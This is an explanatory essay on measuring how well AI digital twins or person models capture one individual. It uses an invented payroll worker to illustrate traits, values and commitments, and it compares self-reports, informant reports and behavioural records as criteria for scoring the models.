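# How to measure whether an AI model captures one particular person

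## What does it mean for a model to capture one person?

A model of a person is a computer program that predicts what one particular person would say or do, imitates them, or acts in their place. Psychologists have fitted statistical versions to people's online records for more than a decade. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, have since made conversational versions easy to build, and there is now a market for them. One vendor of simulated survey respondents, simile.ai, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026).

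Teresa Doyle, an invented example, is 54 and runs the payroll for a school district in Ohio. She spends two hours telling an AI interviewer about her childhood, her jobs, her brother's accident and what she thinks of the police. A researcher pastes the transcript into a language model's instructions and tells the model to answer as Teresa, which is how *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 real Americans. The researcher then asks the model whether Teresa would vote for the new school tax, how much of $10 she would give a stranger, and whether she would take a job in Columbus that pays $15,000 more.

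The model will answer each of these questions, but it is hard to tell whether Teresa would give the same answers. She is the model's target, and fidelity is how closely the model matches her. The term means little until someone specifies the purpose of the match and the evidence used to judge it.

### Three kinds of model

The oldest kind of model takes in a digital footprint, the records people leave by using technology, such as likes, posts, purchases and phone logs. A researcher collects footprints from several thousand people who have also filled in a questionnaire. The data go into a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing they might have done, such as liking a certain page or texting after midnight. A fitting procedure gives each column a weight so that the weighted sums come as close as possible to those people's questionnaire scores. The researcher then applies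 the same weights to Teresa's row to predict her score. If everyone starts at 3.0 for sociability, a liked karaoke bar adds 0.3 and a liked crossword page takes off 0.2, then Teresa, who likes only the crosswords, gets 2.8. The output is a number on a scale the researcher picked in advance. The model can't predict Teresa's answer about the job in Columbus unless many other people have already answered that question.

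A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and an instruction to respond as that person would. Usually the model itself is unchanged, and the data go in the prompt, the text it receives before the question. Park and colleagues put in the interview transcript (about 6,500 words on average), the person's survey answers, or both. The instructions can be very plain. The prompt in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) opens with "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and calls the person's data "behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". When a person's archive is too long for a prompt, builders add a search step called retrieval, which finds the few old messages closest in meaning to the new question and adds only those to the prompt. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten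 years of one team member's private messages.

Fine-tuning changes the model's internal weights by continuing its training on text that the target wrote, until the output resembles that text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) paired excerpts from living authors with descriptions of their content, and trained a model to produce the excerpt from the description. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used more than 70,000 messages from one volunteer's private chats, and also tried combining fine-tuning with retrieval.

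"Fine-tuning" can also mean training on other people's data. Park and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on other participants' interviews and answers. This teaches the model how people with a given life story tend to reply, but the training data includes nothing from Teresa, so her own interview still has to go into the prompt.

### What there is to capture

Every Friday Teresa fills up her car and buys a $5 scratch card at the till. In ordinary speech that is a habit because she does it often. Psychologists usually require more. De Houwer (2019) explains in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* that, under many scientific definitions, the surroundings trigger a habit directly, regardless of the action's expected outcome. One of De Houwer's examples is a regular cinema-goer who keeps eating the popcorn after it has gone stale. Even that example is debatable,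 since the cinema-goer may want the whole cinema evening, popcorn included, and it is difficult to prove that no goal is involved.

A workable definition of a habit is a frequent, largely automatic pattern of behaviour that the person may or may not endorse. Teresa doesn't endorse her Friday scratch cards, and she calls the lottery a tax on people who can't afford it. Frequency alone doesn't show that a behaviour is a habit. *Creatures of habit*, a paper on changing clinicians' routines, also makes this point. Every Monday Teresa rings the pharmacy about her brother Dan's prescription. In the records this call looks much like the Friday scratch card, but she makes it for a reason, and if the pharmacy closed she would find another pharmacy.

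A disposition is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way under certain conditions. Teresa, for example, goes quiet and leaves the room when someone shouts, but people rarely shout at her, so months can pass without a sign of it. A disposition can't be defined simply as what a person would do if the conditions arose, because the conditions can remove the disposition before the person responds. The philosopher David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls that definition simple but false and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. Suppose any provocation would instantly cure a hot-tempered man of his temper. He is hot-tempered now, but nobody who provokes him will ever see it. Anyone who tests people faces a milder version of this problem, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested.

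Traits are broad dispositions on which people differ, and psychologists most often use a standard set called the Big Five. *A methodology for creating and validating psychological stories* describes extraversion as how talkative, assertive and energetic a person is, agreeableness as how good-natured, cooperative and trusting they are, and conscientiousness as how orderly, responsible and dependable they are. Openness covers imagination and intellectual curiosity. Neuroticism is a proneness to anxiety and upset, though some researchers reverse the scale and call it emotional stability.

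*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) uses a questionnaire with 60 statements, twelve for each trait, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Agreeing with half of the statements lowers the trait score (agreeing that one is quiet lowers extraversion, for example), which helps researchers correct for people who agree with everything. Teresa averages 4.6 on conscientiousness and 2.1 on extraversion.

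Neither score measures what she cares about. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose theory sorts values into ten broad kinds such as security, achievement and benevolence, describes values as beliefs, tied to emotion, about which goals are worth pursuing. People hold them across situations, judge actions by them, and consider some more important than others. Most actions serve one value and work somewhat against another, so the trade-off between values guides what a person does. In Schwartz's view, people seldom become aware of their values until two of them conflict. People who rate values one at a time tend to call nearly all of them important, so to find the order, Lake and colleagues showed participants five values at a time and had them pick the most and the least important, over 21 such sets.

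A trait and a value can share a name. A person with the trait of kindness tends to be kind, while a person who values kindness considers it an important aim but may be bad at it. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists doubt this distinction and regard values as surface expressions of traits.

Teresa ranks benevolence first, as a great many people do, but a promise sets her apart. After Dan's accident she told their mother that he would never go into a home, and she has since turned down two better-paid jobs in Columbus because of it. Her promise is a commitment, meaning a value or loyalty that a person endorses on reflection and will make sacrifices to keep. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, finds much the same elements in everyday use of the word, including faithfulness to a promise and the determination to stick to a goal one cares about. *Taking Our Selves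 Too Seriously* quotes the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun on "substantive" commitments, which "give shape to a life, or define an identity". Teresa's promise about Dan is substantive in this sense, unlike her promise to bring a cake on Thursday. Yet the promise about Dan barely shows in her records. She and Dan share a house, so she hardly ever texts him, and the jobs she refused left perhaps one email each.

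### What the model is for

A market researcher who wants to predict Teresa's survey answers can accept a rough likeness of her, because the typical error, such as a 5 where she would have said 6, does little harm. Kinzinger and Hartmann say that every twin is lossy, since no dataset contains a whole person, and that a twin need only be close enough to be useful.

Writing in Teresa's voice is a separate goal. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine a program that answers a person's email without the recipients noticing, or advises the person's grandchildren after the person has died. *PersonalBench* (2026) instructs the model to write so that a reader who knows the author would struggle to spot the imitation. By that standard, Teresa's use of commas matters a lot, and a stranger is a poor judge. Guo and colleagues had friends of their volunteer rank the candidate replies, and then had strangers rank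 them. They also separated small talk ("What news did you see recently?") from questions about lasting opinions, because a reply can sound exactly like someone and still state a view they don't hold.

An agent that acts on Teresa's behalf need not sound like her. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish "personalized" agents, which are tools fitted to a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user. A personalized agent that renews her car insurance can write in a style unlike hers if it gets her a good price, but it must get her priorities right and ask when it is unsure. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) lists both requirements for such an agent, along with keeping up the user's commitments while the user is unavailable. An average score is a bad guide to the agent's quality because ninety-nine well-judged emails do not make up for one that wrongly accepts the job in Columbus. The agents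 in *Habermolt* (2026), a platform for group deliberation, fall between speaking for a user and acting for one. Each interviews its user and keeps notes, then writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the proposals under discussion.

The most demanding use is deciding for people who cannot decide for themselves. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for incapacitated patients. If a stroke left Teresa unconscious, the model would have to predict which treatment she would have chosen, and she could not correct it. Her promise about Dan might bear on that choice, but her scratch cards and her commas do not.

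### Correlation, reliability and validity

Suppose the builders settle on the modest purpose of predicting questionnaire answers. They ask Teresa and four colleagues to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they enjoy parties, and ask a model of each person the same question.

| | Own answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa | 1 | 2 |
| Luis | 2 | 1 |
| Carol | 3 | 4 |
| Glenn | 4 | 3 |
| Denise | 5 | 5 |

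The criterion, meaning the measurement treated as the truth when scoring the models, is the people's own answers. One way to score a model, used by Kinzinger and Hartmann, is by how close its answers are to the person's. The largest possible miss on this scale is 6 points, so a miss of one point scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The five models average 0.87 on this measure.

Correlation instead measures whether the people who are high in one column are also high in the other. It is calculated from each answer's distance from its column's average, which is 3 in both columns. Teresa's own answer is 2 below average and her model's is 1 below, and multiplying these distances gives 2. The products for all five people add up to 8. Dividing 8 by 10, the largest total that columns with this much spread could produce, gives the correlation, written r = 0.8. An r of 1 means that the columns rise together in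 a perfect straight-line relation, −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. Adding a point to every model's answer would leave r at 0.8 but lower accuracy to 0.83, so both figures are worth knowing.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. If Teresa answers ten questions today and again in two weeks, and eight answers match, her test-retest consistency is 80 per cent. The two mismatches might come from a misread question, a bad night or a real change of mind. It makes little sense to count it against a model when it misses an answer that Teresa herself would not repeat, so Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks.

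Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still have no validity. Every count of Teresa's texts to Dan last year gives 11, but that total doesn't measure how much he matters to her. Tests of models carry the same risk. The 0.8 above is evidence that the models track what five people say about parties, but testing whether they track how those people spend their Saturday nights requires a different criterion.

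### One person and the crowd

The models' answers in the table are the same five numbers as the people's own answers, in a different order, so they match the group's average and spread exactly. If we reassigned them in the reverse order of the people's answers, so that Teresa's model answered 5 and Denise's answered 1, the average and spread would stay the same, but the correlation would fall from 0.8 to −1. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses this kind of shuffling to show that a set of predictions can match the average answer to a question, and the spread of answers around it, without matching how each person departs from the average. Similarly, *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) points out that a simulator may produce a realistic average day for an office while getting the individual workers wrong.

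Some users, such as a polling firm, might only need a model of a group. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that the earliest simulations with language models aimed at populations. Researchers gave a model the demographic backgrounds of real people and checked whether it recovered the spread of opinion in each subgroup. But as Kinzinger and Hartmann observe, researchers can combine models of individuals to model any group, and cannot work backward from a model of Ohio women in their fifties to a model of Teresa.

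She can differ from the average in more than one way. Some people give higher answers than others to almost every question, and a general description may help predict that. Other differences are specific to particular questions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do and likes cilantro less. They point out that a description can help predict these differences only if something in it relates to the question. For example, nothing in "Reserved, orderly, 54, works in payroll" relates to cilantro or to a job in Columbus.

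## Who can say what a person is really like: the person, their friends or their behaviour?

The five party-goers' own answers were the standard for scoring their models, but self-reports would be a poor standard for other questions, such as how often Teresa interrupts people. She says she almost never does, while Luis, who sits opposite her, says she does it constantly. In a recording of Tuesday's staff meeting, she interrupts four times in an hour, less often than Glenn but more often than Carol. A model that answers "almost never" is right by Teresa's account and wrong by Luis's. Whether it is right by the recording depends on whether four interruptions in an hour counts as "almost never".

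A tester has to work with self-report (what the person says about themselves), informant report (a description by someone who knows them) and records of behaviour. Each is a measurement of the person with its own typical errors, and there is no infallible fourth source to settle disagreements. Psychologists have compared the three for decades, mostly to find out how well people know themselves, and a tester can use the results to decide which source to trust for which question.

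### The person's own account

Personality research relies mostly on self-report. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, cite a count of one journal's papers from 2003, in which 70 per cent of the studies that assessed personality used only self-report. They also quote an anonymous reviewer who wrote that "the best criterion for a target's personality is his or her self-ratings". The public seems to agree. Vazire and Mehl asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can judge 25 everyday behaviours in themselves and in others they know well. The residents thought people were clearly better at judging themselves on every behaviour except laughing.

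There is a good argument for this view. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire points out that people usually know their own fears, hopes and preferences better than anyone else, and that they remember what they were thinking at the time. Only Teresa knows that she lies awake worrying about Dan. Self-report is also cheap and can cover anything a researcher can ask about.

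But people misremember their past and unknowingly invent reasons for what they did. They want to think well of themselves, but they also want to confirm their existing opinion of themselves, even if it's unflattering. These motives can bias self-reports in different directions, so a tester can't correct for them by subtracting the same amount from everyone's ratings. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire says that some people overrated themselves on qualities such as intelligence and beauty while others underrated themselves, and that the ratings had almost no relation to the facts.

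Ratings also depend on factors other than the target's characteristics, including the rater's attitude to the target and the rater's response style (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025). Response style is a general way of using the scale, such as avoiding the end points. A model can score well by learning Teresa's response style, but that is useful to polling firms and few others.

Teresa's own account of whether she interrupts people deserves little weight. Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) compared what people said they had done during a laboratory task with what observers recorded. People accurately reported whether they had told a joke, but were much less accurate about whether they had interrupted others.

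### Friends, relatives and colleagues

Luis has watched Teresa in hundreds of meetings. He can't recall most of them, but his opinion of her draws on them all, and Vazire and Mehl consider this the great strength of informants. In one medical study they describe, spouses' ratings of patients' hostility correlated with the severity of calcium deposits in the patients' coronary arteries, while the patients' own ratings did not. In another, spouses' ratings of heart-failure patients' efficacy, roughly their ability to manage their illness, predicted survival over four years better than the patients' own ratings alone. The survival result is slightly weaker evidence for informants' insight, because a spouse may simply have noticed how ill the patient was.

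An informant sees only part of a person's life, though. Luis knows Teresa at work, where she is brisk, and has never seen her with Dan. An informant can judge a trait correctly only if Teresa shows it and the informant notices it and interprets it properly. Seeing her often isn't always enough. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined the results of many studies and found that personal closeness adds a good deal to accuracy, particularly for traits that are hard to see from outside. Correlations between self-ratings and other people's ratings ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.41 for extraversion, and from 0.37 to 0.48 when the raters were relatives.

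Those figures measure agreement, which is weaker evidence than accuracy because two people can agree and both be wrong. Vazire found that friends and relatives rated participants more favourably than the participants rated themselves. Informants also depend partly on what the target tells them. If Teresa has told everyone in the office that she is hopeless with money, her colleagues' ratings of her thrift will largely repeat her own.

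### What people do

A recording of Teresa's behaviour doesn't depend on her opinion of herself or Luis's opinion of her, but it's hard to get a recording that represents her. In a laboratory, people know that someone is watching, and the researcher has chosen a situation they might never enter on their own. Major outcomes such as a divorce or a promotion happen in real life, but they have many causes outside the person. Digital footprints cover long stretches of ordinary life, but they miss whatever happens away from the device, including nearly everything Teresa and Dan say to each other.

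Somebody also has to decide what a recording contains. The ten research assistants who coded Vazire and Mehl's sound recordings agreed well about whether a person was talking or watching television. They could not tell from the sound whether someone was reading (their agreement was 0.13), so the researchers dropped that item. More important actions can be even harder to identify. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that their method picks up laughing and talking easily but can't capture helping someone or showing respect. A 30-second clip of Teresa on the phone to the pharmacy would count as phone use, whether or not she was calling to help someone.

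### Shared method bias

A prediction can agree with the measure it is tested against because both are right about the person, or because both came from the same kind of measurement and contain the same errors. Psychologists call the second effect shared method bias. It matters a great deal for digital twins, because their builders often give them a person's description of herself and then score them on more of her answers about herself.

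Testing a model only against self-report can be misleading. Suppose that people's answers to a question are the sum of two parts that vary equally from person to person: how they really behave, and a self-image unrelated to their behaviour. A "behaviour model" predicts only the first part, and a "self-image model" only the second, each perfectly. Each part accounts for half of the variation in the answers, so both models correlate 1/√2, or about 0.71, with self-report, and a tester who uses only self-report can't tell them apart. With accurately recorded behaviour, the behaviour model correlates 1 and the self-image model 0. A "copying model" that reproduces both parts correlates 1 with self-report and 0.71 with behaviour, so the self-report test ranks it above the behaviour model, even though it predicts behaviour less well.

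Something like this often seems to happen in real data. *Psychometric Validation and Nomological Network of the Amsterdam Executive Function Inventory* examines a questionnaire that Ecuadorian adolescents filled in about their own attention and planning. Their scores correlated strongly with their answers to other questionnaires about themselves. The clearest correlations with their families' reports were only 0.15 to 0.18, and none with their teachers' reports exceeded 0.10. Some of the gap may be real, since an adolescent can struggle to concentrate without anyone noticing. According to the paper, its data can't fully separate that possibility from shared method bias.

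The same problem made it hard for psychologists to find out who knows a person best. Shrauger and colleagues (1996), whose work Vazire and Mehl review, asked people to predict whether they would do things such as play cards or forget an appointment, and asked their close acquaintances to make the same predictions about them. People's predictions about themselves proved more accurate, but the researchers checked the predictions by asking those same people six months later what had happened.

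In laboratory studies, by contrast, other people's ratings predicted a person's behaviour better than the person's own. Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996) compared personality ratings with coders' descriptions of how people behaved in the laboratory. On average, acquaintances' ratings correlated 0.44 with these descriptions, and people's ratings of themselves correlated 0.28. According to W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, acquaintances did better in nearly every comparison, including assertiveness and talkativeness. Even strangers can judge visible traits well. Levesque and Kenny (1993) found that the ratings of people who had met someone only briefly correlated 0.65 with that person's extraverted behaviour, compared with 0.39 for the person's own ratings.

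These results probably overstate informants' accuracy. A coder watching a video sees the target from outside, as a friend does, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. Vazire and Mehl consider this objection to their own work and reply that friends form impressions over years, while coders record single events. Their reply is more convincing when a coder ticks "television on" than when a coder judges how assertive somebody seems.

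### Four days of sound

Vazire and Mehl wanted a criterion that came from everyday life and didn't depend on anyone's ratings. They recruited 80 undergraduates, who rated how much they did each of 25 everyday things compared with the average person, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). Each student also named three people who knew them well. About three-quarters of these informants replied, mostly friends and parents, and the researchers averaged their ratings of each student.

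The students then wore a small recorder from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students could not tell when. They could erase anything before the researchers heard it, but they erased fewer than one clip in 10,000. The average student produced about 300 usable clips. Assistants noted where the student was in each clip, what they were doing and with whom. A student's television score, for example, was the share of their clips with a television on. The researchers dropped the behaviours that the recorder couldn't capture and merged two that overlapped, which left 20. They then correlated the scores with each set of ratings.

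| Behaviour | Student's own rating | Close others' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Being with other people | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Being outdoors | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Average of all 20 behaviours | 0.26 | 0.26 |

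Overall it was a tie. Averaging several informants doesn't explain how well the informants did, because a single friend reached 0.23.

The differences between behaviours are less certain. Only those for arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one passed the usual test for ruling out chance, and with 20 comparisons about one will pass by luck. The result for arguing is especially uncertain because arguments appeared in only about 0.2 per cent of clips, which is less than one clip per student. The result for attending class is more reliable because it appeared in about 4 per cent of clips. Students' friends and parents could predict class attendance, but the students themselves could not.

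The average of 0.26 is low partly because the criterion, four days of half-minute clips, gives only a rough estimate of how a person usually lives. Many of the informants were also relatives or hometown friends who rarely saw the student during term. A model that scored 0.26 on this test would have done about as well as the students themselves.

The two sets of ratings also contained different information. Vazire and Mehl used regression, which finds the best weighted combination of several predictors, to see what each set added to the other. Using both raised the average correlation to 0.33. For some behaviours, such as singing and listening to music, the students' ratings and the informants' ratings each added information that the other lacked.

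### Who knows what

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model to explain such differences. The model distinguishes traits by their observability (how easily other people can see them) and their evaluativeness (how good or bad they are to have). Vazire predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others could on traits that are hard to see, such as anxiety, because they have access to their own thoughts and feelings. Vazire also predicted that others would be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves objectively.

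To test this, 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. According to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the form covered 40 traits, and researchers checked the ratings against measures that included an intelligence test and behaviour in a group discussion. To measure anxiety, they had each participant give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their own body. Coders then watched the videos for signs such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

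Participants judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, and friends judged intelligence and creativity more accurately. Their accuracy did not differ on talkativeness and assertiveness. The anxiety result is fairly convincing because the criterion was visible from outside, so any shared method bias should have helped the friends. The tie on talkativeness fits less well with Vazire's claim, in the National Humanities Center essay, that close others should be in a better position to judge overt behaviour.

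"More accurate" here means a higher correlation with the criterion, so rating everyone too generously didn't make the friends less accurate, as long as they put people in roughly the right order. It would have lowered their score if accuracy had meant how close each rating was to the criterion.

Later tests have given the model mixed support. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) reports ability tests of 233 pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18. The pupils estimated their own abilities, and two randomly chosen classmates estimated them too. Among the younger pupils, only classmates could judge verbal intelligence, as the model predicts. But both pupils and classmates made valid judgments of numerical ability and creativity, even though people in the 2010 study had failed to judge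 their own creativity. At 18, pupils could judge their own spatial ability to some extent but their classmates could not, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The researchers had pupils estimate each ability straight after taking the test for it, to get the highest self-estimate correlations they could. This helped the pupils, because one who had just failed to finish a page of number puzzles had fresh evidence that a classmate lacked. The results may therefore reflect feedback more than lasting self-knowledge, and most schoolchildren already get plenty of feedback on their arithmetic.

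People and their friends can agree even about evaluative traits. *Self- and informant-based comparison of Dark Triad scales in German adults* examined questionnaires about narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness, which are highly undesirable traits. Among 402 participants and 335 pairs of a participant and a close informant, self-ratings correlated strongly with informants' ratings on every questionnaire. However, the participants chose their informants and may have picked friends who already knew their faults.

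The part about observability has held up better. Loignon (2024) found that how well a group of raters predicts a leader's effectiveness depends partly on how observable the rated aspect of leadership is. Blatný, Koutná and colleagues (2026), in *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence*, surveyed 296 Czech pupils and their class teachers four times, six months apart. Agreement between pupils and teachers was 0.42 on extraversion, but on neuroticism it was only 0.01 for boys and 0.08 for girls. The study had no outside criterion, so it can't show whether the pupils or the teachers were right. Still, a teacher's notes would give a model very little information about a pupil's anxieties.

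### When the question is what someone values

The asymmetry model makes conflicting predictions about values. It favours the person's own account because values are hard to see, but it also favours other people's accounts because values are flattering or shameful. Teresa, for example, ranks benevolence first, but few people would want to rank it last.

Friends' descriptions of a person agree fairly well with the person's own, on values as well as personality traits. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, compared people's reports of their own values with reports by others who knew them well. The median correlation was 0.47 for four broad groups of values and 0.50 for six groups specific to the local culture, nearly as high as the 0.51 for the Big Five traits.

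They also estimated what agreement would be if the questionnaires contained no random error. The usual method is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both questionnaires had a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.47 would become 0.47 ÷ 0.7, or 0.67. After correction, the medians for both values and traits were above 0.65. The correction removes only random error, so errors that both people share remain, such as a false story that the target tells and the friend believes. People also tend to assume that others resemble them, and friends often do share values, so a friend who simply described himself when asked about Teresa might get quite a lot right.

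The broad groups of values also hide a lot of detail. *Human values and subjective well-being* (Dobewall, 2013) describes self-transcendence as one of four groups in Schwartz's scheme. It combines benevolence, which is concern for the people one sees often, with universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Luis could place Teresa correctly on self-transcendence but wrongly think that she cared mainly about nature.

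Blatný and colleagues found much weaker agreement than Dobewall and colleagues when they asked about importance. Pupils and their teachers rated how important each of seven social skills was, including empathy and self-control, and the average correlations between their ratings ranged from −0.08 to 0.16. A class teacher knows a pupil less well than a close friend does, which probably explains part of the difference. The teachers and pupils may also have understood the question differently, with teachers thinking about what matters in a classroom and pupils thinking about their friends.

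Values also differ from habits like watching television in a deeper way. If Teresa says she rarely watches television but the recorder detects it on every evening, we should trust the recorder. If she says she values her independence, nothing can overrule her so simply, because part of valuing something is considering it worth protecting, and that judgment is hers. Vazire and Mehl similarly concede that inner experience is central to what a person is like, but say that its deliberate part can't, by definition, be measured without asking the person.

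Her answer can still be wrong. Someone can say that family comes first and not visit for ten years. Only the target can report whether she endorses a commitment on reflection, but others can check what she has given up for it. Teresa's questionnaire answer shows what she says she endorses, and the jobs she turned down in Columbus are evidence of what she has given up. A tester who collects only her answer could mistake a sentiment for a commitment, and one who looks only at the jobs could mistake an old habit of staying put for a commitment.

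### Is there any truth to find?

Some psychologists and philosophers would say that it is a mistake to look for the right criterion at all. On this view, known as constructivism, "Teresa is rude" is an interpretation that people produce for their own purposes, and no fact about Teresa makes one interpretation correct. Luis's view of Teresa and her view of herself are then different constructions, and a tester who scores a model against either is recording a preference. Doubts about accuracy research were once influential in psychology. In his textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton), the psychologist David Funder writes that many psychologists deliberately avoided the subject for about thirty years, until the mid-1980s.

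Funder replies that some interpretations can be better than others even without a perfect criterion. Nobody has a perfect criterion for a duck, but if something looks, walks, swims and quacks like one, it very probably is one. Similarly, psychologists can check whether different judges agree about a person and whether their judgments predict what the person does. They call this convergent validation. In another chapter, *Personality Data* (W. W. Norton), Funder warns against discarding a source of evidence because it might mislead, since psychologists have at some point proposed discarding nearly every source for that reason.

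The reply works well for Teresa's interruptions. If Luis, Carol and three recorded meetings all indicate that she interrupts a lot, that claim is better than the claim that she doesn't, whatever one thinks about ultimate truth. The reply works less well when the sources aren't independent. Luis and Carol have lunch together every day, so their agreement about Teresa may be one opinion counted twice.

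The constructivists also have a point about some characteristics. Whether Teresa is funny depends partly on whether people laugh, and no hidden fact about her could make her funny if nobody ever laughed. But this only affects the choice of criterion, so a tester who wants to know whether a model has captured her sense of humour should ask her friends.

### What a tester should collect

A reasonable set of criteria for Teresa would start with her own answers, given twice, two weeks apart, before she has seen anything the model produced. It would also include ratings from at least three people who know her in different settings, such as Dan, Luis and a friend from outside work. Vazire and Mehl's informants each needed only five to ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire online. The researchers told the students that they would never see these ratings. A tester should also tell the informants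 that Teresa won't see their ratings, since this would presumably make them more candid. Everyone should answer the same questions, worded the same way. The tester also needs a sample of Teresa's behaviour from ordinary days, including a weekend, and at least two people should code part of it independently so that the tester can check how well they agree.

None of this should go into the model. If the prompt contains a letter from Dan about his sister, Dan's ratings are no longer an independent check.

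The tester can then score the model against each criterion separately, and score the human judges against the behaviour in the same way. When the same data exist for many targets, regression can show whether the model's predictions improve on the targets' own ratings. If a twin built from interviews adds nothing to what people say about themselves in a five-minute questionnaire, its builders could have used the questionnaire instead.

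When the criteria disagree, simple explanations are worth checking first. Teresa may have compared herself with her family, who all talk at once, while Luis compared her with Carol. She may interrupt only at work. One of the measurements may be too unreliable for the disagreement to mean anything, as was nearly the case with the arguing clips. If the disagreement remains after these checks, a rough guide based on the asymmetry model is to give Teresa's account more weight on how anxious she is and her friends' accounts more weight on how clever she is.

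Averaging the accounts is usually a bad idea. If one account says "almost never" and another says "constantly", the average is "sometimes", which matches neither. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* describes a more useful way to divide them. Many researchers treat the part that self-reports and informant reports share as accuracy. The rest of the self-report is identity, or how people think of themselves, and the rest of the informant report is reputation, or the impression they make on others. A model may capture Teresa's reputation and miss her identity, or the reverse, and which failure matters depends on the purpose. A polling firm wants the answer she would give, even if she is wrong about herself. To predict which treatment she would choose, a model needs to capture the values she would stand by, and her colleagues' impression of her is a poor substitute.

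Playing Teresa the tape of Tuesday's meeting may not resolve the argument about interrupting. In Vazire's experience, small doses of feedback had little effect on how people saw themselves. Teresa may well listen to all four interruptions and say that Glenn had finished speaking. The tester should then report both that the model correctly predicts what she says about interrupting and that it underestimates how often she does it.

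## How does a judge, human or machine, come to know someone accurately?

If a model underestimates how often Teresa interrupts people, a tester will want to know where it went wrong. The model may never have received a record of a meeting, or it may have received one and treated the interruptions as enthusiasm. In 1995 the psychologist David Funder proposed the Realistic Accuracy Model, a general account of how judgments of people succeed and fail. Funder was describing human judges, but much of his account also applies to programs.

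### Four stages

An accurate judgment has to pass through four stages, which Funder calls relevance, availability, detection and utilization. His W. W. Norton chapter illustrates them with someone who runs into a burning building and saves a family. The rescue is relevant because it is evidence of courage. It is available to you only if it happens where you can see it. You may still fail to detect it, perhaps because you are distracted or have broken your glasses. Finally, you have to utilize it correctly, by remembering it and concluding that the rescuer is brave.

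Luis could go wrong at any of these stages in judging how anxious Teresa is. If nothing had worried her since they met, she would have done nothing relevant to that judgment. She does lie awake worrying about Dan, but at home, where Luis can't see her. When she checks her phone eleven times in a meeting on Thursday, he misses it because he is looking at the slides. The following Thursday he notices her checking it, but mistakes her anxiety for boredom.

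Every stage has to succeed, so their success rates multiply. *The Realistic Accuracy Model* (Letzring, 2019) discusses this "multiplicativeness". Suppose one colleague tries to judge each of 1,000 anxious people, and each stage succeeds in 80 per cent of the cases that reach it. Then 800 of the people do something that shows their anxiety, 640 do it where the colleague could see, 512 colleagues notice, and about 410 draw the right conclusion. Most of the judgments fail even though each stage usually succeeds. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and real stages needn't be equally reliable.

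Because the stages multiply, a very weak one also limits how much improving the others can help. If only 10 per cent of anxious people ever show it at work, and the other stages stay at 0.8, about 5.1 per cent of the judgments succeed. Making every colleague a perfect interpreter raises that to 6.4 per cent, while doubling the number of people who show their anxiety raises it to 10.2 per cent. Funder complains that efforts to improve accuracy have traditionally focused on getting judges to think better, which helps only with utilization.

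This calculation ignores lucky guesses. Luis could believe that everyone in payroll is anxious and be right about Teresa without having learned anything from her. The calculation also gives each colleague only one chance. If each colleague had three independent chances, each with a 0.41 probability of success, the probability of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.59³, or about 0.79. This is one reason people judge someone more accurately after knowing them for a long time, but the improvement is smaller if the chances fail for the same reason. If Luis always mistakes phone-checking for boredom, he will still do so after another forty meetings.

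### Useful cues and misleading ones

Detection and utilization happen in the judge's head, so they are hard to observe directly. Psychologists study them with an older method, Egon Brunswik's lens model. They list the cues in a setting, such as the neatness of a desk, and calculate two correlations for each. A cue is valid if it correlates with the target's measured trait, and judges are using it if it correlates with their ratings. Judgments should be accurate when the valid cues and the used cues are largely the same.

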